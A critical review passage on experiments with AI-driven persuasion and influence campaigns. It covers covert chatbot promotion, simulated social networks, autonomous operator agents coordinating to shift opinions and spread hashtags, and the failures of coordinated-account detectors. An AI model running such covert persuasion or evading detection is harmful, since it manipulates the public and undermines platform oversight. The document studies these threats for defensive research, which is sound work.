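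Researchers can measure the effect of secrecy by hiding the persuasion from some participants and revealing it to others. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people shopped for an e-book that they would receive after the experiment. When a chatbot covertly promoted certain books, 61.2 percent of people chose one of them. Another group got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those books. The covert version had the strongest effect, but people in the warned group still chose promoted books much more often than people who simply saw the books displayed.

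Kalla's design did not isolate secrecy in this way, since the stealth chatbot probably argued much less than the open one. If Kalla measured opinions soon after the open conversation, the open chatbot would also have had an advantage, because these effects fade.

The stealth effect of 0.034 standard deviations is also too small to distinguish confidently from zero. If Kalla divided the 3,160 participants into three equal groups, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two groups would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would make the estimate more precise. Even without that adjustment, the true effect is unlikely to be above about 0.12, a third of the effect of one open conversation.

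The open conversation in Kalla's experiment changed people's opinions about ten times as much as the stealth chatbot did, which complicates the ethics of such studies. The open conversation did more harm if the harm lies in changing what people think, but the stealth chatbot was worse, despite having little effect, if the harm lies in doing so without their knowledge.

It may also be hard to change people's opinions back. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes research in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with help from a biased AI. Their views moved towards the AI's, and telling them about the bias before or after the task did not reduce the effect. In PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, one of the researchers said that opinions shifted even among people who did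 not accept the AI's suggestions. A debriefing still matters because people are entitled to know what happened to them. But researchers who hide the persuasion should probably also choose a topic on which a small change of opinion does little damage, or give participants the opposing case at the end.

The hardest problem is moving this design to a public forum, where, unlike in a private chatbot conversation, other people can read and join in. Researchers could recruit a few hundred regular users of r/changemyview and tell them that some replies they get over the next three months may come from AI accounts. Those users would have consented, but everybody else who read or joined the threads would not have. To test covert persuasion in a group conversation with full consent, researchers need a closed site where every member has agreed to take part.

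### Real people among AI accounts

For *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) built a closed site that looked like X, formerly Twitter. Each of the 122 participants used a separate copy, in which the other 30 users were AI accounts discussing universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The AI accounts had already interacted for ten rounds before a participant arrived, so the site had a history of posts, comments and likes.

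The researchers varied the tone of the discussion and what the feed recommended. In the polarised version, the accounts took extreme positions and argued emotionally, while in the moderate version they admitted doubts and engaged with the other side. The feed favoured posts supporting basic income, favoured posts opposing it, or showed equal numbers of each. Participants then had ten minutes to read, like, comment and post.

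Participants noticed the difference in tone, rating the polarised discussion 3.58 for emotionality on a five-point scale, compared with 2.44 for the moderate one. But their opinions on basic income did not change significantly more in one version than in another.

This null result is weak evidence that such a network does not change opinions. With about 60 people in each version of the discussion, the researchers had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least half a standard deviation. They would probably have missed an effect as large as the one Kalla's open conversation produced. The largest average shift, 0.41 points against basic income, came when they combined a polarised discussion with a feed that favoured opponents, but this could easily be due to chance.

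The ethics were fairly straightforward. An ethics committee reviewed the study, the researchers told participants in the instructions that the site was part of an experiment, and participants could leave whenever they liked. Afterwards the researchers debriefed them about the AI accounts. The instructions may have made the experience less realistic, though. The researchers asked people to use the site as they normally would, but also to form an opinion on the topic, which few people set out to do when they open a social media app. About 19 percent of participants didn't like, comment on, repost or follow anything.

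The study also leaves out most of the distinctive features of an influence operation. The AI accounts argued on both sides and did not work for a single operator. They posted nothing new while the participant was on the site, because the researchers wanted everyone to start from the same discussion. The accounts therefore could not answer an objection, join together to pressure a doubter or switch tactics when one failed. Because each participant was the only human on the site, the study could not show how people influence one another, or whether they stop trusting a community once they suspect that some members are fake.

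Researchers could add most of these things by putting real people on a shared site, getting everyone's consent to the possible presence of AI accounts, and running a coordinated campaign in some communities but not others. The main obstacle is the size of such an experiment. Members of a community affect each other's opinions, so their answers are not independent, and researchers need many separate communities to tell a campaign's effect from the peculiarities of one group.

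Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people, divide them into 40 communities of 50, and run the campaign in half of the communities. If only 5 percent of the variation in people's final opinions is between communities, the 2,000 participants would be about as informative as 580 people studied separately, because the sample size must be divided by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05, or 3.45. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, ten hours of participation each would cost £240,000, and ten hours may not be long enough for strangers to become a community. Testing a second tactic or a defence would cost much of that again.

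## Influence campaigns run inside simulated networks

Researchers can repeat an experiment in a simulated network as often as they like without recruiting anyone, and each run takes mainly computing time. For example, *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) simulated three months of activity on 100 channels of the messaging app Telegram in about 29 hours on one graphics processor.

The Reddit experiment also gave this work an ethical motive. In *Learning to Make Friends*, Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) introduce their simulator by describing the backlash against the experiment. They then ask whether researchers could build a copy of a social network that captures how real users behave without compromising anyone's privacy.

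### The case for simulation

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) argues that defenders need simulations to prepare for a new kind of influence operation, run by *AI swarms*. These are groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision.

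A platform can examine the posts of such accounts after removing them, but it usually won't have the instructions behind the posts or know what else the accounts considered doing. In a simulation, researchers can record all of this. Schroeder and colleagues therefore think simulation "may be the only reliable window" into how swarms behave.

They also want to use simulations to test software that detects coordinated accounts. Most detectors search for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence, so they may miss a swarm that varies its behaviour. Researchers can't easily measure how much detectors miss on a real platform, because they rarely know for certain which accounts belong to a campaign. In a simulation they do know, because they created the campaign.

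Schroeder and colleagues also hope that repeated tests could reveal the limits of a swarm's persuasive power. This aim is more ambitious than the other two because it requires simulated users who change their minds for roughly the reasons that people do. Researchers can learn a lot about how AI accounts behave, and something about how to detect them, without a perfect imitation of the public.

### One step of a simulation

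Before a run starts, researchers create the accounts, decide who follows whom, and give each simulated user a persona and usually a starting opinion. The simulation then advances in steps. One simulated user might be the 52-year-old electrician who distrusts newspapers.

The software first assembles the electrician's feed. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses posts from accounts the user follows, search results, trending posts and recommendations. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) recommends up to 100 posts per step, half from accounts the user follows and half from other accounts chosen at random. Rules like these largely determine how far a campaign can spread, and they are much simpler than a real platform's.

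The harness then gives a language model the electrician's persona, some memories and the posts in the feed. Schneider and colleagues store three kinds of memory: past conversations, what the user knows about other users, and the user's opinion on the topic. Before the run, they also give each persona a short personality test to check that the personas differ.

Next, the model chooses an action, such as posting, replying, liking something, following someone or doing nothing. If the action requires text, IO Factory calls the model again to write it. A controller program checks that the rules allow the action before it takes effect.

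Language models are bad at matching how often real users act. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that small changes to the model's instructions moved the share of forwarded messages between 2 and 24 percent, when the real share was about 10 percent. They eventually set the forwarding rate from real data and let the model choose only which messages to forward. Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) leave even less to the model in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, where a conventional program decides when ordinary users read, post or reply, and the language model only writes the text.

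If the electrician shares a post, it may appear in followers' feeds at the next step. When a simulated user sees a post, the software records an *exposure*. A campaign can publish thousands of posts that nobody sees, so researchers need to count exposures as well as posts.

Finally, the software updates the opinions of users who saw something relevant. It can use a formula the designers wrote in advance or prompt the language model for each user's new opinion. The next step begins with the new posts in circulation.

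### IO Factory

The largest influence campaigns described here took place in IO Factory, which Olejnik and colleagues published in August 2026. Schroeder and two co-authors from the *Science* article also worked on IO Factory, so it is partly an attempt to build what that article recommended.

Besides its simulated users and operator agents, IO Factory has a manager agent. The manager has no public account, but it reads reports on the campaign's progress and sends the operators private guidance. The campaign moves through ten phases, from studying the audience to evaluating the results, and each phase limits what the operators may do.

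The researchers chose which opinions to target and in which direction to shift them, and left the individual actions to the agents. One campaign tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. Another tried to reduce trust in public institutions. Olejnik explains in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* that real influence operations have pursued similar goals.

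Each campaign ran 13 times, with 10,000 simulated users and 1,000 operators. The researchers paired every run with a baseline that had the same simulated users and rules, but no operators or manager.

A baseline run without a campaign matters because opinions in a simulated network can drift on their own. In Buitrago López and colleagues' simulator, agreement with a narrative about immigration fell over time even without operators. A small number of operators mostly slowed the fall, so without the baseline their campaign would have seemed to backfire.

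Olejnik and colleagues measure a campaign's success by its *lift*, the change in average opinion during the campaign run minus the change during the baseline run. The lift is positive if this difference is in the intended direction. Suppose a campaign is meant to lower trust in public institutions. If average trust falls from 5.0 to 4.5 on a 10-point scale with the campaign, and from 5.0 to 4.8 without it, the lift is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

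The actual results were as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Opinion | Intended direction | Lift | Exposures measured | Exposures that changed an opinion | Simulated users' posts on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for eating insects | Up | 0.132 | About 495,000 | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| Trust in Russia | Up | 0.130 | About 495,000 | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| Trust in public institutions | Down | 0.336 | About 597,000 | 90.4% | 42.6% |

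All three opinions shifted in the intended direction, and the shifts are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for each). They were small, roughly 1 to 3 percent of the scale.

The campaign against public institutions had a larger lift partly because it produced more exposures and far more of those exposures changed an opinion. But the two campaigns also differed in content and in how many opinions they targeted, so we can't conclude that trust in institutions is unusually easy to damage.

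It is also unclear how much the campaigns changed what simulated users talked about. The researchers found that public institutions came up in 42.6 percent of the posts they measured, but they didn't track this in the baseline runs. Simulated users might have discussed public institutions nearly as much without a campaign.

### How IO Factory turns an exposure into an opinion

After each exposure that enters the measurement, a language model acting as a judge reads the post. It scores the post's relevance to the opinion in question, which way it points, how persuasive it is, and how confident the judge is in its reading. The software then calculates how far the user's opinion moves:

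change in opinion = persuasiveness × trust × update weight × repetition × update rate × confidence × direction

The table explains each factor and gives an illustrative value.

| Factor | Meaning | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | How convincing the post is | Judge | 0.6 |
| Trust | How far this user trusts the account | User's settings | 0.5 |
| Update weight | How readily this user changes opinion | User's settings | 1 |
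| Repetition | A discount for posts the user has already seen | Designers' rule | 0.8 |
| Update rate | How fast this opinion can move in general | Designers | 0.1 |
| Confidence | How sure the judge is of its reading | Judge | 0.9 |
| Direction | Whether the post pushes the opinion up or down | Judge | −1 |

Suppose the electrician sees a post attacking public institutions for the second time. The factors other than direction multiply to 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0216. Because the post is hostile to institutions, the electrician's trust falls by that amount, for example from 5 to 4.9784. If an update would take an opinion below 0 or above 10, the software sets it to 0 or 10 respectively.

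These small movements add up. Each simulated user had about 50 measured exposures in the campaign for insects and Russia. Roughly six exposures as strong as the one in the example, on top of whatever happened in the baseline, would produce a lift of 0.132.

The designers therefore had a lot of control over the size of the lift. If they had set the update rate to 0.2 instead of 0.1 in this example, the same post would have moved the electrician's trust twice as far, and the campaign would have looked about twice as effective with the same posts and audience. Olejnik and colleagues chose the factors because research on persuasion suggests these matter, but the team has not yet calibrated the formula against data on real people.

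They also built in much of the result's direction. As long as the other factors are positive, a post against public institutions can lower a simulated user's trust or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Real people sometimes react against a message, especially if they dislike the sender, but the simulated users in IO Factory can't. A campaign that reaches enough of them is therefore almost certain to have a positive lift. The low p-values show that the simulator produces this result reliably, which is a much weaker claim than that the campaign would persuade real people.

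The manager agent also receives reports of how far the simulated users' opinions have moved. Someone running a campaign on a real platform can count likes and replies but cannot directly observe what readers believe. The simulated campaign can therefore adapt to the same number that the researchers use to judge it.

Olejnik and colleagues state repeatedly that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. In a separate account, Olejnik claims that AI systems can now operate a whole influence campaign. The runs support this claim for a campaign inside the simulator, where the agents chose permitted actions through all ten phases without a person directing each action. A campaign on a real platform would be harder because it would face moderation, which Olejnik and colleagues leave to future work. Reddit hid the posts of most of the accounts that the Zurich researchers tried to launch.

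Operators may also reach simulated users too easily. About half of those users had some interaction involving an operator. By contrast, Schroeder and colleagues note that in a 2016 Russian operation on Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Reach in IO Factory depends on its follower network and feed rules, which its designers can change.

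IO Factory is more useful for comparing campaigns under stated assumptions. It records each step, so researchers can trace a change in opinion back to the judge's scores, the exposure that preceded them, and the account that wrote the post. They could test whether a different feed reduces exposure to a campaign, then check whether the result holds under several plausible update formulas. A defence that works under all of them would be a better candidate for testing on a real platform than one that works only with a particular update rate.

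Olejnik and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100,000 users and 10,000 operators. Olejnik writes that the results of the larger runs were consistent with those of the smaller ones, but the research paper presents that run only as evidence that the software works at that scale. The main runs all used one language model, Gemma 4 31B. The software could also run with other models, but the researchers have not shown that these would produce the same lifts.

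### Asking the model what a user now thinks

Researchers can ask the language model for a simulated user's opinion instead of writing a formula to update it. Buitrago López and colleagues did this in a network of 1,000 accounts, with operators controlling between 0 and 45 percent of them. The software gave the model a user's persona and asked it five questions about whether the campaign's central claim was true, once before any exposure and at four points during the run. At those four points, it also gave the model every post the user had read so far. The researchers then measured how much the answers had changed.

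An advantage of simulating users with a language model is that they can reject a bad argument, or even move further from its position. But the simulation still relies on assumptions about how people change their minds, and these are now in a model that nobody fully understands instead of a formula that anyone can inspect. The model might treat a post as evidence because it was trained to respond helpfully to the text it is given, while a real person might scroll past.

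Buitrago López and colleagues compared three kinds of campaign but ran each on a different topic, so the results don't show which kind works best. Their campaign to introduce a new narrative reached more than 80 percent of ordinary users when operators controlled 30 percent of the accounts. They describe operator shares this high as stress tests, and few real campaigns could control nearly a third of a platform's accounts.

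In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) used self-reported opinions to study whether a message is more persuasive when it comes from several accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't test this with one-to-one conversations. Schroeder and colleagues are particularly worried about messages from several accounts, because seemingly independent voices could create a false impression of consensus.

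In each of Usman and Williamson's trials, 12 simulated users discussed a question about platform policy for six rounds and reported their position on a scale from −3 to +3. After the first round, every user saw five posts at a time, one of them from the campaign. A single account wrote all the campaign posts in some trials, while four accounts took turns in others. Every user saw the same number of campaign posts either way, so a difference between the two versions could not be due to reach. It would be very hard to control exposure this precisely on a real platform.

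The four accounts did not reliably move opinions further than one account did. They moved opinions 0.057 points further among four smaller models (95 percent interval from −0.009 to 0.125) and 0.040 points less among three larger models (95 percent interval from −0.113 to 0.035).

This is useful evidence about language models, but people may respond differently. Somebody might give in to four neighbours after ignoring one, because they want to fit in or assume that four people can't all be wrong. A language model playing that person may not be swayed by numbers in this way. Usman and Williamson say that their results do not predict effects on people, and that coordinated campaigns could still gain from reaching more users or choosing their targets.

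Their result also exposes a gap in IO Factory's design. IO Factory compares 1,000 coordinated operators with none, so the lift it measures combines the effect of coordination with the effect of adding many posts on one side of an issue. A third set of runs, with 1,000 operators who pursued the same goal without a manager or shared plan, would help separate the two effects.

Usman and Williamson also found a problem with using language models as judges. In an exploratory stage of their project, two models independently classified where simulated users stood on a claim. The models agreed on only 43.6 percent of the labels and disagreed about which way the treatments had moved opinion. The researchers decided not to rank the treatments. IO Factory's lifts depend on this kind of judgement, and its authors plan to check their judge against human ratings.

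### How operator agents coordinate

Orlando and colleagues focused mainly on how the operators behave. They wanted to know whether AI accounts would start to coordinate without a person directing them, and how much the accounts would need to know about each other first.

The network had 50 agents, which all ran on the model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators, whose task was to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 were simulated users with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's position and half against it.

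The researchers varied how much the operators knew. In the first setting, the operators shared a goal but didn't know who else was working towards it. In the second, they also received a list of their teammates. In the third, they knew their teammates and met privately every five steps to review their results and suggest what to do next. Another agent then combined their suggestions into a plan. The researchers ran each setting three times, for 50 steps each time.

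| What the operators had | Re-shares that went to other operators | Comments that went to other operators | Similarity in what pairs of operators re-shared | Simulated users' re-shares per operator post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared goal | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| A list of teammates | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| A list of teammates and joint planning | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.19 |

When operators knew their teammates, 96 percent of their re-shares went to each other, up from 82 percent. Joint planning didn't raise this share further, but it led different operators to re-share the same posts more often. The researchers concluded that telling AI accounts who their allies are can produce almost as much coordination as having them plan together.

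If that is right, a group of AI accounts that need only a list of names would have no central controller for a platform to find and no plans for it to intercept, so defenders could not rely on either method to disrupt a campaign.

However, the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Orlando and colleagues write that no operator received explicit guidelines for coordinating, but in an appendix they describe the prompt for the second setting as adding both "explicit instructions for coordination" and the list of names. Some of the increase may therefore come from operators following an instruction to work together. To test the effect of awareness alone, researchers would have to add the names and change nothing else.

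In the first setting, 82 percent of the operators' re-shares were of teammates' posts, even though the operators didn't know who their teammates were. Each had nine teammates among 49 other accounts, so random re-sharing would have produced about 18 percent. The result is less surprising given that the operators were all told to spread a hashtag that nobody else was using at first, so re-sharing posts that contained it would lead them to each other. This may look like coordination to a platform, and may be just as effective, but it doesn't require the accounts to recognise each other as allies.

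The study was also small. With only ten operators, the network of interactions between them was already close to its maximum density in the second setting, which left little room for planning to make a visible difference. The researchers acknowledge that three runs per setting are too few for a useful significance test on the re-share figures. They reported very low p-values for some other measures, such as the similarity of the operators' posts, but calculated them from many pairs of posts or accounts within the same few runs. Those pairs are not independent, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. Each step took about an hour to compute and each run about 50 hours, which may explain why there were so few runs.

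Simulated users re-shared the operators' posts more often when the operators were better organised, but they didn't comment on the posts more, and the operators' audience didn't become more varied.

The researchers could also read the reasons operators gave for their actions. One operator's stated reason for re-sharing a post was that several teammates had already engaged with it. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice, but investigators of a real campaign would rarely have even a stated reason.

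### What the operators and the users each represent

An operator agent in one of these simulations is a language model with instructions, a memory and the ability to post, just like an AI account in a real influence operation. But the simulated electrician is a language model standing in for a person with a body, a job, friends and a lifetime of experiences that the persona doesn't mention.

Simulated campaigns are like car crash tests in this respect. Engineers crash a real car, so they can see directly how it crumples, but what they learn about the passengers depends on how closely the dummies resemble human bodies.

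Simulations can therefore give fairly direct evidence of what AI accounts can do. If ten operator agents promote each other's posts without a person choosing each action, AI accounts are capable of this. The same run can't show that 40 people would have passed the hashtag on. For that, researchers need to know how closely their simulated users behave like real people, which they can establish only by comparing them with human data.

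A simulation can show that AI accounts are capable of some behaviour without showing that real campaigns will use it. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reported that AI had made influence campaigns faster and larger, but that their content was still unsophisticated and of low quality. Models have improved a great deal since that November 2025 report, but the people who run real campaigns may be less careful than researchers, or may find that low-quality content is good enough.

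Operators may also behave differently if researchers change a detail that seems unimportant. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of a game in which each player either cooperates with or betrays the other. They gave the agents the same persona in different formats. Agents running on GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with a plain version and 23.0 percent of the time with a more descriptive one. For one DeepSeek model, the largest difference between formats was only 7.7 percentage points.

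Ye and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated social network of 100 agents. Rewriting personas from bullet points into prose hardly affected whether GPT-5.2 agents chose to post, reply, re-share or stay silent, but it often changed whom they replied to or re-shared. Ye and Ferrara had also worked on Orlando and colleagues' study, which relied on one model and reported no tests of alternative persona formats. Its findings about coordination would be much more convincing if they held across several models and several versions of the instructions.

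If the simulated users are too easily impressed, operators that adapt to their feedback will learn tactics that might fail on real people. Researchers can reasonably study how operators divide their work or share information, but they should be more careful about drawing conclusions from which messages the operators learn to use.

A related difficulty in testing detectors is that they have to pick out the campaign from everything else on the platform. To test whether detectors can do this, Antonakaki and Ioannidis created campaigns of 5 to 20 fake channels, with language models writing posts about fictional events and organisations. They inserted these campaigns into a recording of real Telegram messages, without posting anything on Telegram, and also inserted some of them into a simulated copy of the network.

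In the real recording, simple detectors found only the kinds of campaign they were designed for. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It separated the campaign's channels from real ones perfectly or almost perfectly whenever the campaign posted its message four times a day. It did poorly when campaigns posted less often: at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

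Inside the simulated network, the same detector did little better than chance, even on a type of campaign that it had found perfectly in the real recording. This was partly because the campaign's channels published more ordinary posts there, which diluted the signal. But it was mainly because the simulated ordinary channels all reacted to the same news in the style of the same language model, which made them about 40 times more similar to each other than real channels were. When the researchers set the detector to catch 80 percent of the campaign's channels, it also flagged more than half of the ordinary ones.

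Schroeder and colleagues' proposal to test detectors on simulated swarms therefore seems to work better with a recording of real posts than with a simulated public, at least until simulated users become more varied. But the people in a recording can't respond. In the fully simulated network, some ordinary channels began to repeat the campaign's claims after seeing them, and the detector wrongly flagged several of those channels as members of the campaign. That problem would not have appeared in a test with a recording, although only real users could show how common it is.

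## Whether simulated people respond as real people do

The most direct way to check whether simulated users respond as people do is to rerun an experiment already done on real people and compare the results.

### Rerunning Facebook's voting experiment

In a study published in 2012, Bond and colleagues, including Kramer of the emotional contagion study, tested two voting messages on 61 million Facebook users on the day of the 2010 US midterm elections. Some users saw an informational message, which reminded them to vote and linked to their polling place. Others saw a social message, which also showed the faces of friends who had already voted. The social message raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points among the people who saw it, while the informational message had no detectable effect. The social message produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through influence between friends.

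In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) repeated the experiment with 20,000 simulated users. They took demographic profiles from US census data and a follower network from Twitter, and matched the two at random. A language model then gave each user a political stance and a usual likelihood of voting, such as "conservative-leaning low-turnout". Users with more education or more demanding jobs ran on more capable versions of GPT-4.1.

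The simulation covered the 30 days before an election. Whenever a simulated user logged in, it saw up to five posts and rated how likely it was to vote, from 0 to 4. In some runs, a banner above the rating question urged users to vote. The social version of the banner also showed how many users planned to vote, up to six of them whom the user followed, and the question "Will you?" On election day, the model decided whether each user voted. The researchers ran the whole experiment five times.

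| Result | Facebook users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the social message on turnout | 0.39 points | 3.9 points |
| Effect of the informational message | None detected | None detected in three of five runs |
| Votes gained through other users for each vote gained directly | 4.7 | 0.4 |

The simulation correctly found that the social message worked better than the informational one, and that some of its influence spread to users who had not seen it. But it made the direct effect ten times too large, and the spread between users far too small relative to the direct effect.

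The agreement on direction is fairly weak evidence that simulated users respond as real people do. The social banner contained everything in the informational banner plus a stronger hint, so a model that simply followed hints would also have put the two in the right order. The final voting prompt also reminded the simulated users of their most recent answer to the question beneath the banner, whereas the Facebook researchers checked whether people had really voted.

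Shirani and Bayati suggest that the direct effect was larger partly because simulated users could see the message for a month instead of a day. They also note that other campaigns contacting voters have raised turnout by 1 to 10 percent, a range wide enough to include most positive results. In an interview with Kwok (2025), in *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over*, Shirani added that real people get distracted and may forget a reminder to vote after seeing a friend's post about a soccer game. Shirani thought influence spread less in the simulation because real relationships are deeper: "if I see my wife vote, that means a lot to me". These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. Showing the banner only on election day would be an easy way to test the first explanation.

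*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) also reports agreement with human results. Simulated users engaged with news more when the researchers added verified news to their feeds. The researchers found that this effect matched the direction of one in a field experiment where people had received more news, and was similar in size relative to the amount of news added. However, the field experiment measured how much news people watched, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows. The researchers also excluded simulated users who never did anything, although many real users mostly read.

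This comparison included no human benchmark for their most striking result. When two added news posts appeared near the top of a 40-post feed, simulated users directed 40.8 percent of their actions at news, up from 1.1 percent without added news. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but a language model that reads all 40 posts in one prompt may do so for different reasons and to a different degree.

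### Whether the models already knew the result

The GPT-4.1 models' training data could easily have included the results of the Facebook experiment. Bond and colleagues published them in *Nature* more than a decade before the simulation, and other researchers have discussed them widely. Shirani and Bayati report no test of whether the models could identify the experiment.

Memory of the result could explain why the simulation got the direction right and the size wrong. Each simulated user either votes or doesn't, so reproducing an effect of 0.39 percentage points means changing the decisions of only about 4 in every 1,000 users. A model that has learned that people vote when their friends do may change many more. The results are consistent with both this explanation and Shirani's, which is that simulated users are less distracted.

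*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes ways to rule out this kind of leakage. Researchers can train their own model, use one whose training data they can inspect, or study a setting they can show is newer than the training data. For example, they could run a new experiment on consenting people and simulate it before publishing the results.

Models can also recognise an experiment's purpose without remembering a particular result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports an audit of 576 social simulations from 350 papers. PIMMUR is an acronym for six requirements. The list below gives the share of simulations that met each one, among those that gave enough information to judge.

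| Requirement | Meaning | Met by |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Simulated people differ from each other | 85.4% |
| Interaction | They respond to each other, not to summaries written by researchers | 92.6% |
| Memory | They retain and update what they have learned | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Their instructions don't tell them to show the behaviour under study | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | The model can't tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
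| Realism | Researchers compare the results with human data, not just with a theory | 36.1% |

Only 14 of the 576 simulations, or 2.4 percent, met all six criteria. Six recent models, given the instructions from the simulations, correctly identified the purpose in 65.2 percent of cases. Earlier models did so in 50.8 percent of cases in a pilot review of 39 papers. The two figures come from different sets of papers, so they aren't directly comparable, but more capable models are probably better at identifying the purpose.

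The audit also included reruns of five experiments with corrected designs. In the original version of one, on how fake news spreads, simulated people were told to favour information that fit their existing beliefs. Without that instruction, the share who believed the fake news fell from 56 to 33 percent. In another, which tested the idea that the enemy of my enemy is my friend, simulated people were originally told exactly who liked whom. When they had to work this out from conversation, the share of groups that fit the theory fell from 61 to 34 percent. Results on how messages change in retelling and on following the majority also changed. The only result that held up was that a few members of a growing network end up with most of the friends.

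These reproductions show that small design choices can produce a result, but they don't show that the corrected versions behave more like real people. People tend to favour information that fits their beliefs, so the simulation with the biased instruction might have predicted the spread of fake news better. But it isn't evidence that simulated people develop this bias on their own. The audit also relied on language models to judge whether instructions steered the outcome, and these models agreed only moderately with human judges.

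### Imitating what people write

Simulated users also need to write roughly what real users would, since each post becomes part of what others read. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) tested this with political posts on X from the first half of 2023. They asked a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to write posts as particular politicians and replies as particular ordinary users, in English and German. One version of the model received only examples or a description in its prompt, while the other was trained further on real posts and replies.

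BLEU, one of the measures used to compare each generated text with what the person actually wrote, scores the overlap in words and phrases from 0 to 1. For English replies, the prompted model scored 0.019 and the trained one 0.239. For German replies, training raised the score only from 0.005 to 0.021. A realistic reply can score low on BLEU because it can use entirely different words. But the prompted model also did poorly on simpler measures. Its German replies were about twice as long as the real ones, and their sentiment barely correlated with that of the real replies (0.07).

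The researchers also trained a program to predict whether a user would reply to a post. It was right about 98 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in German. The English figure is probably inflated, because the researchers counted every unanswered post as one the user had chosen to ignore, even though the user may never have seen it. The program could therefore have learned partly whose posts reach a user, rather than which posts the user wants to answer.

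A larger, newer model would probably write better, but not necessarily more like a particular person. Most simulations rely on prompting alone, which Münker and colleagues found was often not enough. They recommend measuring how realistic the simulated users are before running a simulation, in the language and setting it will use, and reporting these scores next to its findings.

Safety training creates another problem for research on harmful content. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) reports that asking models directly whether a user with a given profile would reshare a post triggered refusals. If simulated users refused to share hateful posts, the simulation would make a hateful campaign look less dangerous than it is.

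### How simulated readers change their minds

Most tests of simulated networks compare overall outcomes, such as how polarised a population becomes. A simulation can match these outcomes even if its simulated people don't respond as real people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a single step, in which a person reads some comments and reconsiders an opinion.

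Researchers asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three comments from r/changemyview, rated their agreement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. They then gave six language models the same task. For each participant, a model received the same three comments and the person's demographics, personality, familiarity with the topic and starting opinion.

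Five of the six models showed no significant bias towards one side in the final opinions they predicted. Their predictions for individuals were off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on average, while the sixth model was off by 0.90. Some of this accuracy came from the models having each person's starting opinion, which people often kept.

Finding no significant bias also doesn't show that simulated and real people respond the same way. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses a stricter method called an equivalence test. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, and conclude that the results match only if the data rule out a larger one.

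Pohl and colleagues did find differences when they looked beyond the average. The models generally predicted too many neutral opinions and too few extreme ones. Their simulated opinions also shifted more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. In a simulated network, this could make a campaign appear to slowly move the whole public, when in reality most people would ignore it and a few would change their minds a lot.

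The models also failed to predict which comments people found convincing. Their rankings had almost no correlation with the participants' rankings (between −0.04 and 0.02). People disagreed with each other so much that no single ranking could have predicted them well. But the models ranked the comments much more consistently than people did, as if some were better arguments. IO Factory's chosen update rule relies on this kind of judgement about which arguments are convincing.

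When the six models predicted people's starting opinions from their demographics and personality, all six were inaccurate, and their predictions of final opinions became biased. This is a problem for simulations with many rounds, because each round starts from the opinions simulated in the previous one. Pohl and colleagues expect the errors to grow, though their experiment covered only one round.

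Removing demographics and personality from the prompt made no consistent difference in the three models tested this way. If that holds more generally, telling a model that a simulated user is a 52-year-old electrician adds little compared with telling it what that user already thinks about the topic.

A simulator can also match people's average behavior without matching how they respond to a change. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined conversations in which a chatbot either challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Real users pushed back after 20.5 percent of challenges and 8.2 percent of endorsements. A simulator running on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1 percent of the time in both cases.

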